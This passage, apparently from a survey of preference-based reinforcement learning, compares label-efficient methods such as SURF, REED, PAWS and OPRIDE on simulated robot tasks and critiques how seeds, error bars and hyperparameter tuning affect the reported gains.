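The second addition, temporal cropping, makes several training examples out of each label. SURF stores pairs of 60-step segments, cuts a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps from each, and keeps the teacher's label. The two stretches have the same length but can start at different points. This assumes that the teacher would give the cropped pair the same label, which is safe for a steady gait but riskier for a robot arm that pushes a puck into the hole in the last five steps of a segment, because the crop may remove the reason for the preference.

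SURF's headline result comes from Window Open, a Meta-World task. With 400 labels, SURF reached a success rate of about 100%, matching an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE reached about 50%. Park and colleagues report that PEBBLE needs 2,500 labels, about six times as many, for comparable performance. They take this number from the original PEBBLE paper instead of running PEBBLE with more labels themselves.

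The PEBBLE paper used 10-step segments on Meta-World, while SURF used segments of 50 to 60 steps. Each label compares two segments, so PEBBLE's 2,500 labels cover 50,000 steps of behaviour and SURF's 400 cover 40,000 to 48,000. The sixfold saving in labels almost disappears when measured in steps. The PEBBLE paper also did not test fewer than 2,500 labels on Meta-World, so the method may have needed fewer. The comparison at 400 labels is better evidence because both methods ran under the same conditions.

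Park and colleagues tested the two additions separately and together on the walker with 100 labels. Pseudo-labels and cropping each improved on PEBBLE, and the combination did best. The pattern was similar on Window Open with 400 labels and on Hammer with 10,000. Randomly rescaling the recorded states helped less than cropping, and adding random noise to them made performance worse. SURF outperformed PEBBLE on the walker with 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels, most clearly with 50 and 100. All of these results are averages over five runs.

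### RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net

*Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces *RUNE*, which changes what the agent does between queries by adding a bonus for behaviour on which the reward models disagree. Suppose the three models give one step 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and another step 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. Both average 0.2, but only the second earns a bonus, because its predicted rewards have a standard deviation of 0.33. The agent therefore seeks out behaviour whose reward is still uncertain given the labels so far.

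Disagreement sampling uses a similar signal, but it can only pick from what the agent has already done. RUNE rewards the agent for trying behaviour whose predicted reward is uncertain. The paper tests this on manipulation tasks with a scripted teacher.

In PEBBLE, the reward model only has to fit the labels, and the critic, which drives the agent's policy, then learns from the reward model's output. *Meta-Reward-Net* (MRN) also checks whether the trained critic ranks the labelled segments as the teacher did, and it adjusts the reward model if not. Metcalf and colleagues caution that this might let the policy bias the reward function meant to evaluate it, and they call for further investigation.

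### REED: learning how the world responds

Fifty labels cover at most 100 short segments, while the replay buffer holds hundreds of thousands of steps. REED, the method of Metcalf and colleagues, uses those steps to train the reward network on how the environment responds to actions.

One part of the network compresses the state and another compresses the action. A third part combines them and learns to predict the compressed form of the next state. This training needs no labels because the recordings contain the next state. The reward is then a linear function of the combined representation. Two actions that lead to similar outcomes should have similar representations, so a label about one also helps estimate the reward of the other.

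There are two versions. The *distillation* version maximises the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual next states, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The *contrastive* version is trained to pick the actual next state from a set of candidates. With distillation, the network can make every prediction perfect by compressing all states to the same vector, but the representation is then useless. This often happened on Meta-World, where successive observations look very similar. The contrastive version avoids this problem because identical vectors would make the candidates indistinguishable.

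The earlier *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares REED with PEBBLE and PrefPPO in its main table. For the 2024 paper, Metcalf and colleagues also ran SURF, RUNE and MRN, using ten seeds, the oracle teacher and disagreement sampling in all experiments. The table shows normalised return averaged over training and uses the contrastive version of REED.

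| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
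| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Mean | | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

REED has the highest mean and beats PEBBLE in eight of the ten rows. SURF beats PEBBLE in nine, though often by little. RUNE's mean equals PEBBLE's because it does much better on the quadruped but worse on the cheetah and Button Press. RUNE's bonus leads the agent away from the best behaviour it has learned, which lowers its average over training, so RUNE might compare better if measured at convergence. The spread between runs is mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, which makes many of the smaller differences in the table unreliable.

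The paper's abstract claims more than its table supports. It states that REED with 50 labels matches the performance of existing approaches with 500 on the quadruped, the walker and the cheetah. PEBBLE with 500 labels scores 0.56, 0.74 and 0.86 on these tasks, while the better version of REED with 50 labels scores 0.65, 0.66 and 0.70, so the tenfold saving holds only on the quadruped. On the walker, REED needs 100 labels to pass PEBBLE's 0.74, a fivefold saving among the budgets tested. On the cheetah, REED scores only 0.77 even with 200 labels, below PEBBLE's 0.86, so the saving is less than two and a half times.

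The abstract also states that REED reaches 83% of the baseline's performance on the quadruped with 50 labels. But in the table, the two versions of REED score 0.65 and 0.31, and MRN scores 0.83.

### Where REED's gains come from

REED requires a different network from PEBBLE's, one that handles states and actions separately before combining them. Metcalf and colleagues checked whether the new network alone could explain the improvement and concluded that it has no meaningful effect. That conclusion fits the two walking tasks but not Meta-World:

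| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with the new network | Contrastive REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In all four Meta-World rows, the new network without the prediction task does at least as well as the full method. The averages are uncertain, with spreads of up to 0.26, but they provide no evidence that the gain on the robot arm comes from learning the dynamics. The new network's advantage also shrinks as the number of labels grows. With 20,000 labels, it scores 0.72 on Button Press, the same as PEBBLE.

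A second test replaced the prediction task with one that ignores dynamics. These agents saw images instead of lists of numbers, and the network had to recognise altered versions of the same image. Averaged over five budgets from 50 to 1,000 labels, PEBBLE scored 0.29 on the quadruped, PEBBLE with the image task scored 0.50, and the distillation version of REED scored 0.64, so the image task alone accounts for about 60% of REED's gain. On the walker, the same three scores were 0.09, 0.20 and 0.43. Extra training on unlabelled recordings seems to help even when the task ignores dynamics, and learning the dynamics adds more.

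### Later methods and the shared baseline

These methods date from 2021 to 2024. Several of the 2026 studies discussed above focus less on saving labels than on where the labels come from. Katkuri and colleagues, for instance, get labels from a vision-language model. Their label budget counts calls to that model, which are much cheaper than human answers, so each label saved is worth less.

PEBBLE has remained the common point of comparison, and Li and colleagues still run SURF and RUNE as well. One would expect PEBBLE to score the same everywhere on a given task and budget. This is hard to check, because papers choose different budgets and many show only curves. The closest matches are these, all with the oracle teacher:

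| Source | Task | Labels | Steps per segment | Runs | PEBBLE's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Smith and Abbeel | Walker | 1,400 | 50 | 10 | matches true-reward baseline |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Walker | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.85 of baseline, averaged |
| Lee, Smith and Abbeel | Quadruped | 1,400 | 50 | 10 | matches true-reward baseline |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Quadruped | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.86 of baseline, averaged |
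| Metcalf and colleagues | Quadruped | 2,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.94 of baseline, averaged |
| Lee, Smith and Abbeel | Window Open | 2,500 or more | 10 | 10 | matches true-reward baseline |
| Park and colleagues | Window Open | 400 | 50 | 5 | about 50% success |

The locomotion results are compatible, because an agent that catches up with its baseline late in training still has an average below 1, as method B did in the example above. The effect is stronger on Button Press. Cheng and colleagues report a success rate of 100% for PEBBLE with the oracle teacher, while Metcalf and colleagues report scores of 0.66 with 10,000 labels and 0.72 with 20,000. The label budgets may differ between the papers, but doubling the labels raised the score by only 0.06, so the scoring method is the more likely cause of the gap.

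The set-ups also differ. Lee, Smith and Abbeel choose queries by entropy, whereas Park and colleagues and Metcalf and colleagues use disagreement. The input matters even more. With 500 labels on the walker, PEBBLE scores 0.74 when it receives the body's positions and velocities, and 0.11 when it receives images. A claim that a method beats PEBBLE therefore means little without the budget, the segment length, the input and the measure. Comparisons in which one group ran every method are the safest to trust, although the group may have tuned its own method more carefully than the others, a problem the next section discusses.

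### Labels saved and simulation spent

Counting only labels makes everything else look free. PEBBLE's exploration phase uses no labels, but it takes 10,000 environment steps. Lee, Smith and Abbeel include these in their learning curves, so they do not hide the cost. It is also small, at 2% of a walker run of 500,000 steps and 1% of a quadruped run of a million. The other methods differ in what they spend:

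| Change | Environment steps | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration before the first label (PEBBLE) | 10,000 more | little |
| Recomputing stored rewards (PEBBLE) | none | one pass over the buffer after each session |
| Choosing uncertain pairs | none | predictions for a larger batch of candidate pairs |
| Pseudo-labels and cropping (SURF) | none | 10 to 100 unlabelled pairs for every labelled one |
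| Exploration bonus (RUNE) | same total, but more of them exploratory | little |
| Critic's feedback to the reward model (MRN) | none | additional updates of the reward model |
| Predicting the next state (REED) | none | repeated training on all stored steps |
| Queries from recent behaviour (QPA) | none | little |

Most of these changes use more computation to reduce the number of labels needed, which is usually worthwhile. Some also save environment steps, because the agent learns sooner when the reward model becomes accurate sooner. A score averaged over training combines this gain in speed with the saving in labels. If REED scores higher than PEBBLE with 50 labels, REED's agent may end up walking better, or it may learn to walk equally well in less time.

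Extra training is easy to run in a simulator, but on a physical robot it can take more time than a smaller label budget saves. At 50 steps per second, the rate of the clips in PEBBLE's human demonstrations, 500,000 steps take nearly three hours of continuous movement. Cutting the budget from 500 labels to 50 saves a person between 22 and 38 minutes, at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured. If the method with fewer labels needs a quarter more steps to reach the same performance, the robot has to run for about 40 minutes longer.

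The person's working day may not get much shorter either. The ten sessions on the walker are 20,000 steps apart, or nearly seven minutes of robot time. With 50 labels in total, each session takes 15 to 25 seconds, and the person waits the rest of the time. Ten sessions spread over an hour may be harder to staff than a single block of 500 questions, but none of the measures above includes the number of sessions or the time between them.

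## Random seeds and hyperparameter tuning

The label savings claimed for REED, SURF and similar methods are differences between averages, usually over five or ten training runs. Runs can differ widely even with the same code, task and label budget. Researchers also choose many settings before the runs they report, normally by looking at the true reward. Both the variation between runs and this tuning affect how far a reader can trust a published gain.

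### Why runs of one method diverge

A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, so changing it changes the random choices in a training run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) lists several sources of randomness in reinforcement learning: chance events in the task, the agent's exploratory actions, the initial weights of the networks, and software or hardware that doesn't repeat a calculation exactly. Two runs with the same seed can therefore still differ.

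Preference-based training adds more sources of randomness to reinforcement learning. PEBBLE's three reward networks also start from random weights, and each query session begins with a random draw of candidate pairs. With the Stoc and Mistake teachers, chance also affects the labels.

Early labels affect which data the agent collects later. Suppose a walker agent has a budget of 500 labels and receives 50 in its first session. In one run, the first batch happens to include a clip in which the walker takes a step. The reward model learns to favour stepping, the agent practises it for the next 20,000 steps, and the second session compares different gaits. In another run, every clip in the first batch shows the walker on the ground. The agent practises lying in whichever position the reward model scores highest, so the second session has few better clips to compare. A small difference in the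 first batch can grow over ten sessions. Methods that learn from fixed recordings avoid this feedback, but their initial weights and choice of pairs still vary between runs.

Returns vary widely between runs even without a reward model. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and soft actor-critic directly on the true reward, with 100 runs on each of 59 tasks, 48 of them from the DeepMind Control Suite. On the task where the walker only has to stand, PPO's returns ranged from about 200 to 900.

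Tanaka and Mahmood also measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, as a share of the full scale. Over the last 100,000 training steps, it averaged 33% for PPO and 25% for soft actor-critic. These averages cover 21 tasks and exclude those on which at least one of the four algorithms they compared barely learned. PrefPPO is built on PPO and PEBBLE on soft actor-critic, so both inherit this instability, and labels can add more.

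### Ways to summarise a set of runs

Suppose that eight runs of one method on a Meta-World task end with success rates of 0, 0, 90, 96, 98, 100, 100 and 100%. The mean is 73%. Papers add one of several other numbers, which are easy to confuse:

- The *standard deviation* is a typical distance between a run and the mean, here 45 points. It describes how much runs differ, and it doesn't shrink systematically as researchers add runs.
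- The *standard error* is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 16 points. It describes how uncertain the mean is, and it shrinks towards zero with more runs.
- A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true mean. The usual formula multiplies the standard error by 2.36 for eight runs, which gives a range from 35% to 111%.
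- The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarter of the runs and averages the rest, here 90, 96, 98 and 100, for a result of 96%.

Many papers draw a shaded band around a learning curve. With ten runs, a band of one standard deviation is more than three times as wide as a band of one standard error, so the same data can look noisy or precise depending on which band the paper uses.

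### When each run either succeeds or fails

In the example, the upper limit of 111% is impossible. The formula assumes that the mean of a few runs roughly follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when most runs lie near 0 or near 100. The mean of 73% is also misleading, because no run came within 15 points of it. Someone who trains a single robot with this method has roughly a one-in-four chance of complete failure and otherwise gets an excellent agent.

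The interquartile mean of 96% does not reflect the failures because the two lowest runs, which it excludes, are the two that failed. If the run at 90% had also failed, the interquartile mean would have fallen to 73.5%. For results like these, listing every run or stating that six of eight reached at least 90% is more informative.

Using a standard test, Tanaka and Mahmood found that about 68% of their PPO and soft actor-critic results departed significantly from a normal distribution. Some distributions had a long tail and others had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed, and the range of one standard deviation around the mean did not reach the failed group.

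PEBBLE's 37 ± 45% success rate on Hammer in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may also combine runs that mostly succeeded with runs that failed completely, since two runs at 92% and three at zero would give roughly these figures.

A small number of runs can easily miss this kind of failure. If a method fails in 30% of runs, the probability of seeing no failure is 34% with three seeds, 17% with five and 3% with ten. If researchers compare two identical methods with this failure rate, using five seeds each, the number of successful runs will differ by at least two in about 30% of comparisons. When each run's success rate is either 0 or 100%, that difference makes one method appear better by at least 40 percentage points.

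### How many seeds a comparison needs

For two methods with the same standard deviation $s$ and $n$ runs each, the 95% confidence interval on the difference between their means is

$$\text{observed difference} \pm t \cdot s \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. It is larger for small samples, because a few runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 25 points, less than PEBBLE's on Hammer, the results are as follows:

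| Seeds per method | Multiplier $t$ | 95% interval on the difference | Chance of detecting a true gain of 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | ±57 points | 16% |
| 5 | 2.31 | ±36 points | 29% |
| 10 | 2.10 | ±23 points | 56% |

"Detecting" here means that the interval excludes zero. With three seeds, a method could raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, and the data would still be compatible with no improvement. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points takes about 50 runs per method.

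Small samples also exaggerate the gains that pass the test. With five seeds, an observed gain has to exceed 36 points to pass, so if the true gain is 25 points, every comparison that passes overstates it by more than 11. If researchers publish mainly the comparisons that pass, the literature will overstate gains too.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give guidelines for using calculations like these to choose the number of runs in advance. They warn that the error rates become inaccurate if the data violate the test's assumptions, as success rates near 0% and 100% do.

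### Recommended practice

Agarwal and colleagues recommend methods that work with three to ten runs per task, because most laboratories can't do 50. They mainly recommend combining the runs from all tasks. For example, four tasks with ten runs each provide 40 normalised scores, and the interquartile mean averages the middle 20.

A *stratified bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty of the interquartile mean. For each task, a program draws ten runs at random from the ten available, and it can draw the same run more than once. It then computes the interquartile mean of the 40 draws and repeats this thousands of times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

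Agarwal and colleagues checked this method on 200 runs of one algorithm across 26 Atari games. The intervals were reliable with samples of ten runs but too narrow with three. They also recommend publishing the scores of all runs and plotting the share of runs above each possible score, which would reveal a group of failed runs. They advise against simply labeling results "significant" or "not significant", since such a test can miss a real effect or, with enough data, pass a trivial one.

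These recommendations matter for DeepMind Control tasks such as Walker. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined nine algorithms on six tasks from the suite. Earlier papers had claimed that eight of the nine improved on at least one of the others, but most of the eight didn't consistently rank above the algorithms they were said to beat. They concluded that many of the reported improvements came from chance.

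B-Pref follows much of this advice. Its main comparison uses ten runs, the interquartile mean and 95% intervals, and its appendix adds means, medians and learning curves. But it reports each task separately, so each interval is computed from only ten scores. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs.

### Reporting in ten studies

Ten studies of preference-based learning, published between 2021 and 2026, give a rough idea of how many runs are usual, though they are not a random sample. Four use ten runs for their main results: PEBBLE, B-Pref, the 2024 REED paper and PAWS. Five use five runs for all or many of their results: SURF, RIME, the noise study by Li and colleagues, the vision-language study by Katkuri and colleagues, and *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for choosing queries from a fixed set of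 recordings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* started with three seeds and later added six more.

Five of the ten allow a rough check of the claimed gains against a 95% interval:

| Study | Runs | Summary and error measure | Gains compared with the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 10 | interquartile mean, 95% bootstrap interval | no new method to compare |
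| Metcalf and colleagues | 10 | mean and spread between runs | 3 of 10 comparisons with PEBBLE clearly larger |
| *Repairing Reward Functions* | 3, later 9 | interquartile mean in the larger experiment | some comparisons not significant |
| Taranovic and colleagues | 10 | mean ± 2 standard errors | 3 of 10 Meta-World tasks larger with 500 labels |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 | mean ±, not defined in the table captions | 7 or 4 of 10 tasks larger, depending on what ± means |

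The row for Metcalf and colleagues uses a standard deviation of 0.2, which is typical of their results. With ten seeds, the interval on a difference is ±0.19. REED's lead over PEBBLE clearly exceeds this margin for the walker and the cheetah with 50 labels, and for the quadruped with 500. On Sweep Into with 10,000 labels, the gain of 0.19 is about equal to the margin.

In Cheng and colleagues' five runs on the quadruped, Skip led Oracle by 156 points, which is well within the interval of about ±240 that the same calculation gives.

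*Repairing Reward Functions* added runs to rule out chance as the reason for its method's lead. It reports the interquartile mean of nine runs, which drops the two best and two worst and averages the middle five. From the second round of labels onward, the new method's mean was at least as high as every competitor's in all four environments, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. Three of the environments had fewer rounds than in the original experiment because of the computation required.

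### PAWS and the value of combining tasks

PAWS updates its policy from whole segments instead of single steps. Taranovic and colleagues tested it on ten Meta-World tasks with 50 and 500 labels. The comparisons here are between the transformer version of PAWS and the best competing method on each task.

With 500 labels, PAWS beats the best competitor by more than the interval on Door Open, Push Back and Sweep Into. On Door Open, it reaches 96 ± 1%, compared with 87 ± 2% for Preference Transformer, an earlier method. On three other tasks a competitor has the higher average, and on the remaining four PAWS's lead is too small to distinguish from chance.

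The average over all ten tasks is much more precise, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. PAWS averages 78.2% and Preference Transformer 73.5%. Combining the reported standard errors gives an interval of about ±1.2 points around this 4.7-point gain, so it is well supported even though most of the gains on individual tasks are not. With 50 labels, PAWS leads by only 1.5 points, less than the interval of ±2.5. These intervals apply to the ten tasks tested and don't indicate how PAWS would do on others.

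The scores themselves may be too high. Taranovic and colleagues evaluate each agent repeatedly during training, using 25 episodes each time, smooth the results over eight neighbouring evaluations and report the peak. Eight evaluations contain 200 episodes, so if an agent's success rate stayed at 75%, its average over them would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If training contained ten separate stretches of this length, the highest of the ten averages would be almost 5 points too high on average. Reporting the peak also favours methods whose performance fluctuates, and finding the peak requires the benchmark's success test.

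Taranovic and colleagues took this procedure from Hejna and colleagues' work on CPL, so their comparisons at least treat all methods alike. Agarwal and colleagues found an Atari comparison that did not. The published scores for one algorithm, CURL, were the highest it reached during training, and they appeared to beat those of an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER in the same way, its scores were far above CURL's.

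### OPRIDE and the undefined error bar

Yang and colleagues gave OPRIDE and its competitors only ten labels per task. They do not state in their captions whether the number after ± is a standard deviation or a standard error. With five runs, a standard deviation is 2.2 times the standard error, so which one they reported matters when judging small gains.

On the task of pushing an object back, OPRIDE scores 17.7 ± 2.0 and the best competitor scores 14.0 ± 1.1. If the ± values are standard deviations, the gain of 3.7 exceeds the interval on the difference, which is about ±2.5. If they are standard errors, the interval is more than twice as wide and is larger than the gain. Across the ten tasks in the main table, the gain over the best competitor exceeds the interval on seven tasks if the values are standard deviations and on four if they are standard errors. On two tasks, a competitor has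 a higher average than OPRIDE.

The results also vary between tables. With ten labels on the pushing task, OPRIDE scores 59.1 ± 5.4 in the main results and 50.9 ± 1.8 in a later test of different label budgets. For pushing a coffee cup, the two averages are close, at 59.4 and 56.7, but the number after ± falls from 24.8 to 2.8. The paper does not explain either difference. New seeds could be the cause, in which case five runs gave a poor estimate of the spread.

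### Settings specific to preference learning

A *hyperparameter* is a setting that researchers choose before training, such as the size of a network or how fast its weights change. Lee and colleagues tuned every hyperparameter of every algorithm separately for each environment. This gives each method a good chance on each task, but the scores measure performance after tuning rather than what a user would get on a new task.

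Some settings exist only because the agent learns from labels. These are B-Pref's choices for PEBBLE:

| Setting | Control Suite | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per segment | 50 | 25 |
| Queries per session | 50, 100 or 200 | 50 or 100 |
| Steps between sessions | 20,000 (walker), 30,000 (quadruped) | 5,000 |
| Reward networks in the ensemble | 3 | 3 |
| Exploration steps before the first label | 10,000 | 10,000 |

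The number of reward model updates after each feedback session is also a hyperparameter, but B-Pref's tables of settings do not list it. Too few updates leave the new labels partly unused, while too many can make the model overfit a small number of labels.

With these settings, PEBBLE needs ten sessions on the Control Suite but 200 on Meta-World, where a person would have to return for each one during a single run. B-Pref also tunes ordinary settings to the task. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, is five times as high for the walker as for the quadruped.

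### Measured sensitivity

Few studies vary these settings one at a time, and the results differ by setting. Lee and colleagues found that changing how labels are spread over the sessions helped little, but that query selection clearly affected results on the quadruped.

The length of the segments used to update the policy can matter a good deal. Taranovic and colleagues trained PAWS's preference model once on 500 labelled pairs of 64-step segments, then varied the segment length used for policy updates. The average success rate over ten Meta-World tasks fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. The labels were the same each time, so the 14-point drop comes only from how the algorithm used them.

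OPRIDE lowers the discount factor at steps where its value estimates disagree most, which gives future rewards less weight. Yang and colleagues tried six values for the lower discount factor on four Meta-World tasks. The table shows normalised returns, with the average over the tasks in the last column.

| Lower discount factor | Bin picking | Button press, wall | Door closing | Faucet closing | Average |
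|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.1 | 77.6 | 88.4 | 58.1 | 74.1 |
| 0.6 | 87.8 | 77.4 | 89.9 | 58.2 | 78.3 |
| 0.7 | 93.3 | 77.7 | 94.8 | 73.1 | 84.7 |
| 0.8 | 84.6 | 71.0 | 90.0 | 61.4 | 76.8 |
| 0.9 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 91.1 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| 0.95 | 70.9 | 68.1 | 87.6 | 57.4 | 71.0 |

OPRIDE's lead over IDRL depends on the value of the lower discount factor, although Yang and colleagues describe OPRIDE as robust to this setting. IDRL, its strongest competitor on the main Meta-World tasks, averages 73.3 on the same four tasks. OPRIDE leads by 11 points at 0.7 and falls slightly behind at 0.9 and 0.95. The share of steps that get the lower discount factor matters about as much. OPRIDE again averages 84.7 at 30%, the share Yang and colleagues chose, but 70.8 at 10% and 73.9 at 50%.

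Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to put a number on the benefit of tuning each task separately. Write $\Gamma(e,h)$ for the normalised score on task $e$ with setting $h$, and $N$ for the number of tasks. The sensitivity is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \; - \; \max_h \frac{1}{N}\sum_e \Gamma(e,h)$$

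The left-hand term is the average score when each task uses its own best setting. The right-hand term is the best average score that a single setting can reach across all tasks.

For OPRIDE's discount factor, 0.7 is the best value on all four tasks, so both terms are 84.7 and the sensitivity is zero. The sensitivity is also zero for the share of steps, where 30% is best on every task. A user who knows these values gains nothing from tuning them again for each of these tasks. A user who doesn't know them could lose up to 14 points, so a setting with zero sensitivity can still be important.

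The zero may also be partly due to chance. Without the 0.7 row, a different value would score highest on each of the four tasks. On faucet closing, 0.7 scores almost 12 points higher than the next-best value. The scores for the chosen setting are the same in both ablations and in the main results, so they evidently come from the same runs, and one lucky batch of runs could produce both peaks.

Choosing the hyperparameters with the best score tends to favor settings that had lucky seeds. Suppose a researcher tries 12 equally good settings, with five seeds each and a standard deviation of 25 points across seeds. Each setting's average then has a standard error of 11 points, and the highest of the 12 averages will, on average, be 18 points above the true value. If the researcher reports those runs next to a competitor with default settings, the new method will look about 18 points better than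 it is. Running the chosen setting again with fresh seeds removes this bias.

Unequal tuning can also skew comparisons between methods. Taranovic and colleagues used the recommended settings for the competing methods. Yang and colleagues kept the original settings for several competing methods but cut the number of labels to ten, and those settings may not suit so few labels.

### Labels spent on tuning

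Tuning with a scripted teacher takes only computer time. When people provide the labels, each agent that learns online needs labels for its own clips. Twelve settings with five seeds and 1,000 labels per run require 60,000 labels. At three to five seconds per label, judging the clips would take a person 50 to 83 hours, all before training the agent that a paper describes as needing 1,000 labels. Tuning separately for four environments, as in B-Pref, would take 240,000 labels.

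Lee and colleagues searched a wider range for PrefPPO on Meta-World, with four intervals between sessions and five session sizes, which gives 20 combinations. At 10,000 labels per run, trying each combination once on one task would take 200,000 labels.

The labels used for tuning can cancel out a gain in label efficiency. If a new method needs 100 labels per run and an older one needs 500, the new method saves 400 labels per run. Tuning it over 12 settings with five seeds each uses 6,000 labels, which takes 15 further runs to recover, assuming the older method works without tuning.

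Tuning requires fewer labels with a fixed dataset. The agent doesn't generate the clips, so all 12 settings can learn from the same 1,000 labels. This works for hyperparameters such as the learning rate or OPRIDE's discount factor, but changing the segment length or the rule for choosing queries still requires new labels.

Researchers also need a way to choose the best hyperparameter settings. The benchmarks use the true reward or the success test, but neither is available when someone teaches a task through preferences because nobody can write its reward. Held-out labels are one substitute. Taranovic and colleagues, for example, can stop training their preference model when its accuracy on such labels stops improving. But with only 100 held-out labels, an accuracy estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A reward model can also predict labels well on old clips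 and still give the agent the wrong rewards for new behavior.

People could instead compare the trained agents directly. Twelve settings form 66 pairs, so five judgements per pair would require only 330 labels. Most of the labels would be needed to train the agents.

### Whether settings transfer between tasks

Tuning would matter less if researchers could find good settings once, on benchmark tasks with a known reward, and then reuse them. Several results support this. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tuned PEBBLE separately for each environment but ended up with the same ensemble size and exploration phase in all four. OPRIDE lists one discount factor and one share of steps for all its tasks, although Yang and colleagues recommend a larger share for harder tasks.

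PAWS provides the best evidence. Its main setting is the *effective sample size*, which controls how many of the labelled segments substantially influence the policy. Taranovic and colleagues fixed it at 10% for all ten Meta-World tasks and kept that value when ten non-authors each labelled 50 pairs for Button Press and Door Open. Each of the ten runs used one person's labels, so the spread across runs reflects differences between people as well as seeds.

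A PAWS variant had the highest average on both tasks. On Door Open, the better variant reached 86.0 ± 3.0% and the best competitor 76.9 ± 4.4%, a gap larger than either interval. On Button Press, the lead was two points, well within the interval. The hyperparameter setting worked well enough with human labels, but no one tested whether another would have worked better.

The same study also shows that the best percentage of influential samples does not transfer between label budgets. In a test on three Meta-World tasks, PAWS did best at 10% with 500 labels. With 50 labels, the best value was substantially larger, presumably because 10% of 50 leaves only about five comparisons with much influence. The human-label experiment used 50 labels per run, so 10% was probably not the best choice. Taranovic and colleagues used 30% for four simulated walking and running tasks. They suggest that fixing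 the number of influential samples instead of the percentage might carry over better between label budgets.

B-Pref uses learning rates that differ fivefold between the walker and the quadruped, so settings can differ even within one suite and for the same kind of task. A fairer test would tune each method on some tasks, freeze its settings, and report results only on other tasks. The gap between these results and those of agents tuned separately for each task would estimate how much performance a user loses on a new task, where only people can judge the result.

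## Crowd labels on the DeepMind Control walker

The small human-label experiments with PAWS and RIME showed that these methods can learn from people. Testing whether a scripted teacher is a good substitute for people requires training the same kind of agent on both sources of labels and comparing the results. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, and a group at Apple did it with a large crowd in 2024.

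### The 2017 comparison

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks from OpenAI Gym that run on the same physics engine as the DeepMind Control Suite. The robots include a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". For each task they trained one agent on 700 human labels, and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from an oracle teacher. Contractors provided the human labels for six tasks, and one of the researchers provided them for the other two.

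They first removed a penalty for large motor forces from the true rewards, because a person watching a video can't see those forces. They also stopped episodes from ending when a robot falls, since an agent can learn something about the task from the ending alone.

Human labels were usually slightly less useful than the oracle's synthetic labels. Depending on the task, 700 human labels were as useful as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. On the ant task, however, human labels gave clearly better results. The contractors were instructed to prefer an ant that stands upright, and to compare speed only if both ants were upright or neither was. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The instructions may therefore explain the advantage, and a program that followed the same priorities might have done as well.

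On seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels were often about as useful as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be due to labelling errors, disagreements between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. In the racing game Enduro, however, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the game's score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but people rewarded any progress towards doing so.

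The human results come from a single run per task, while the synthetic results average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Runs differ enough that a lead on any one task could be due to chance. On the hopper, one contractor also didn't follow the labelling schedule, which made the agent's progress irregular.

### Fifty votes for every pair

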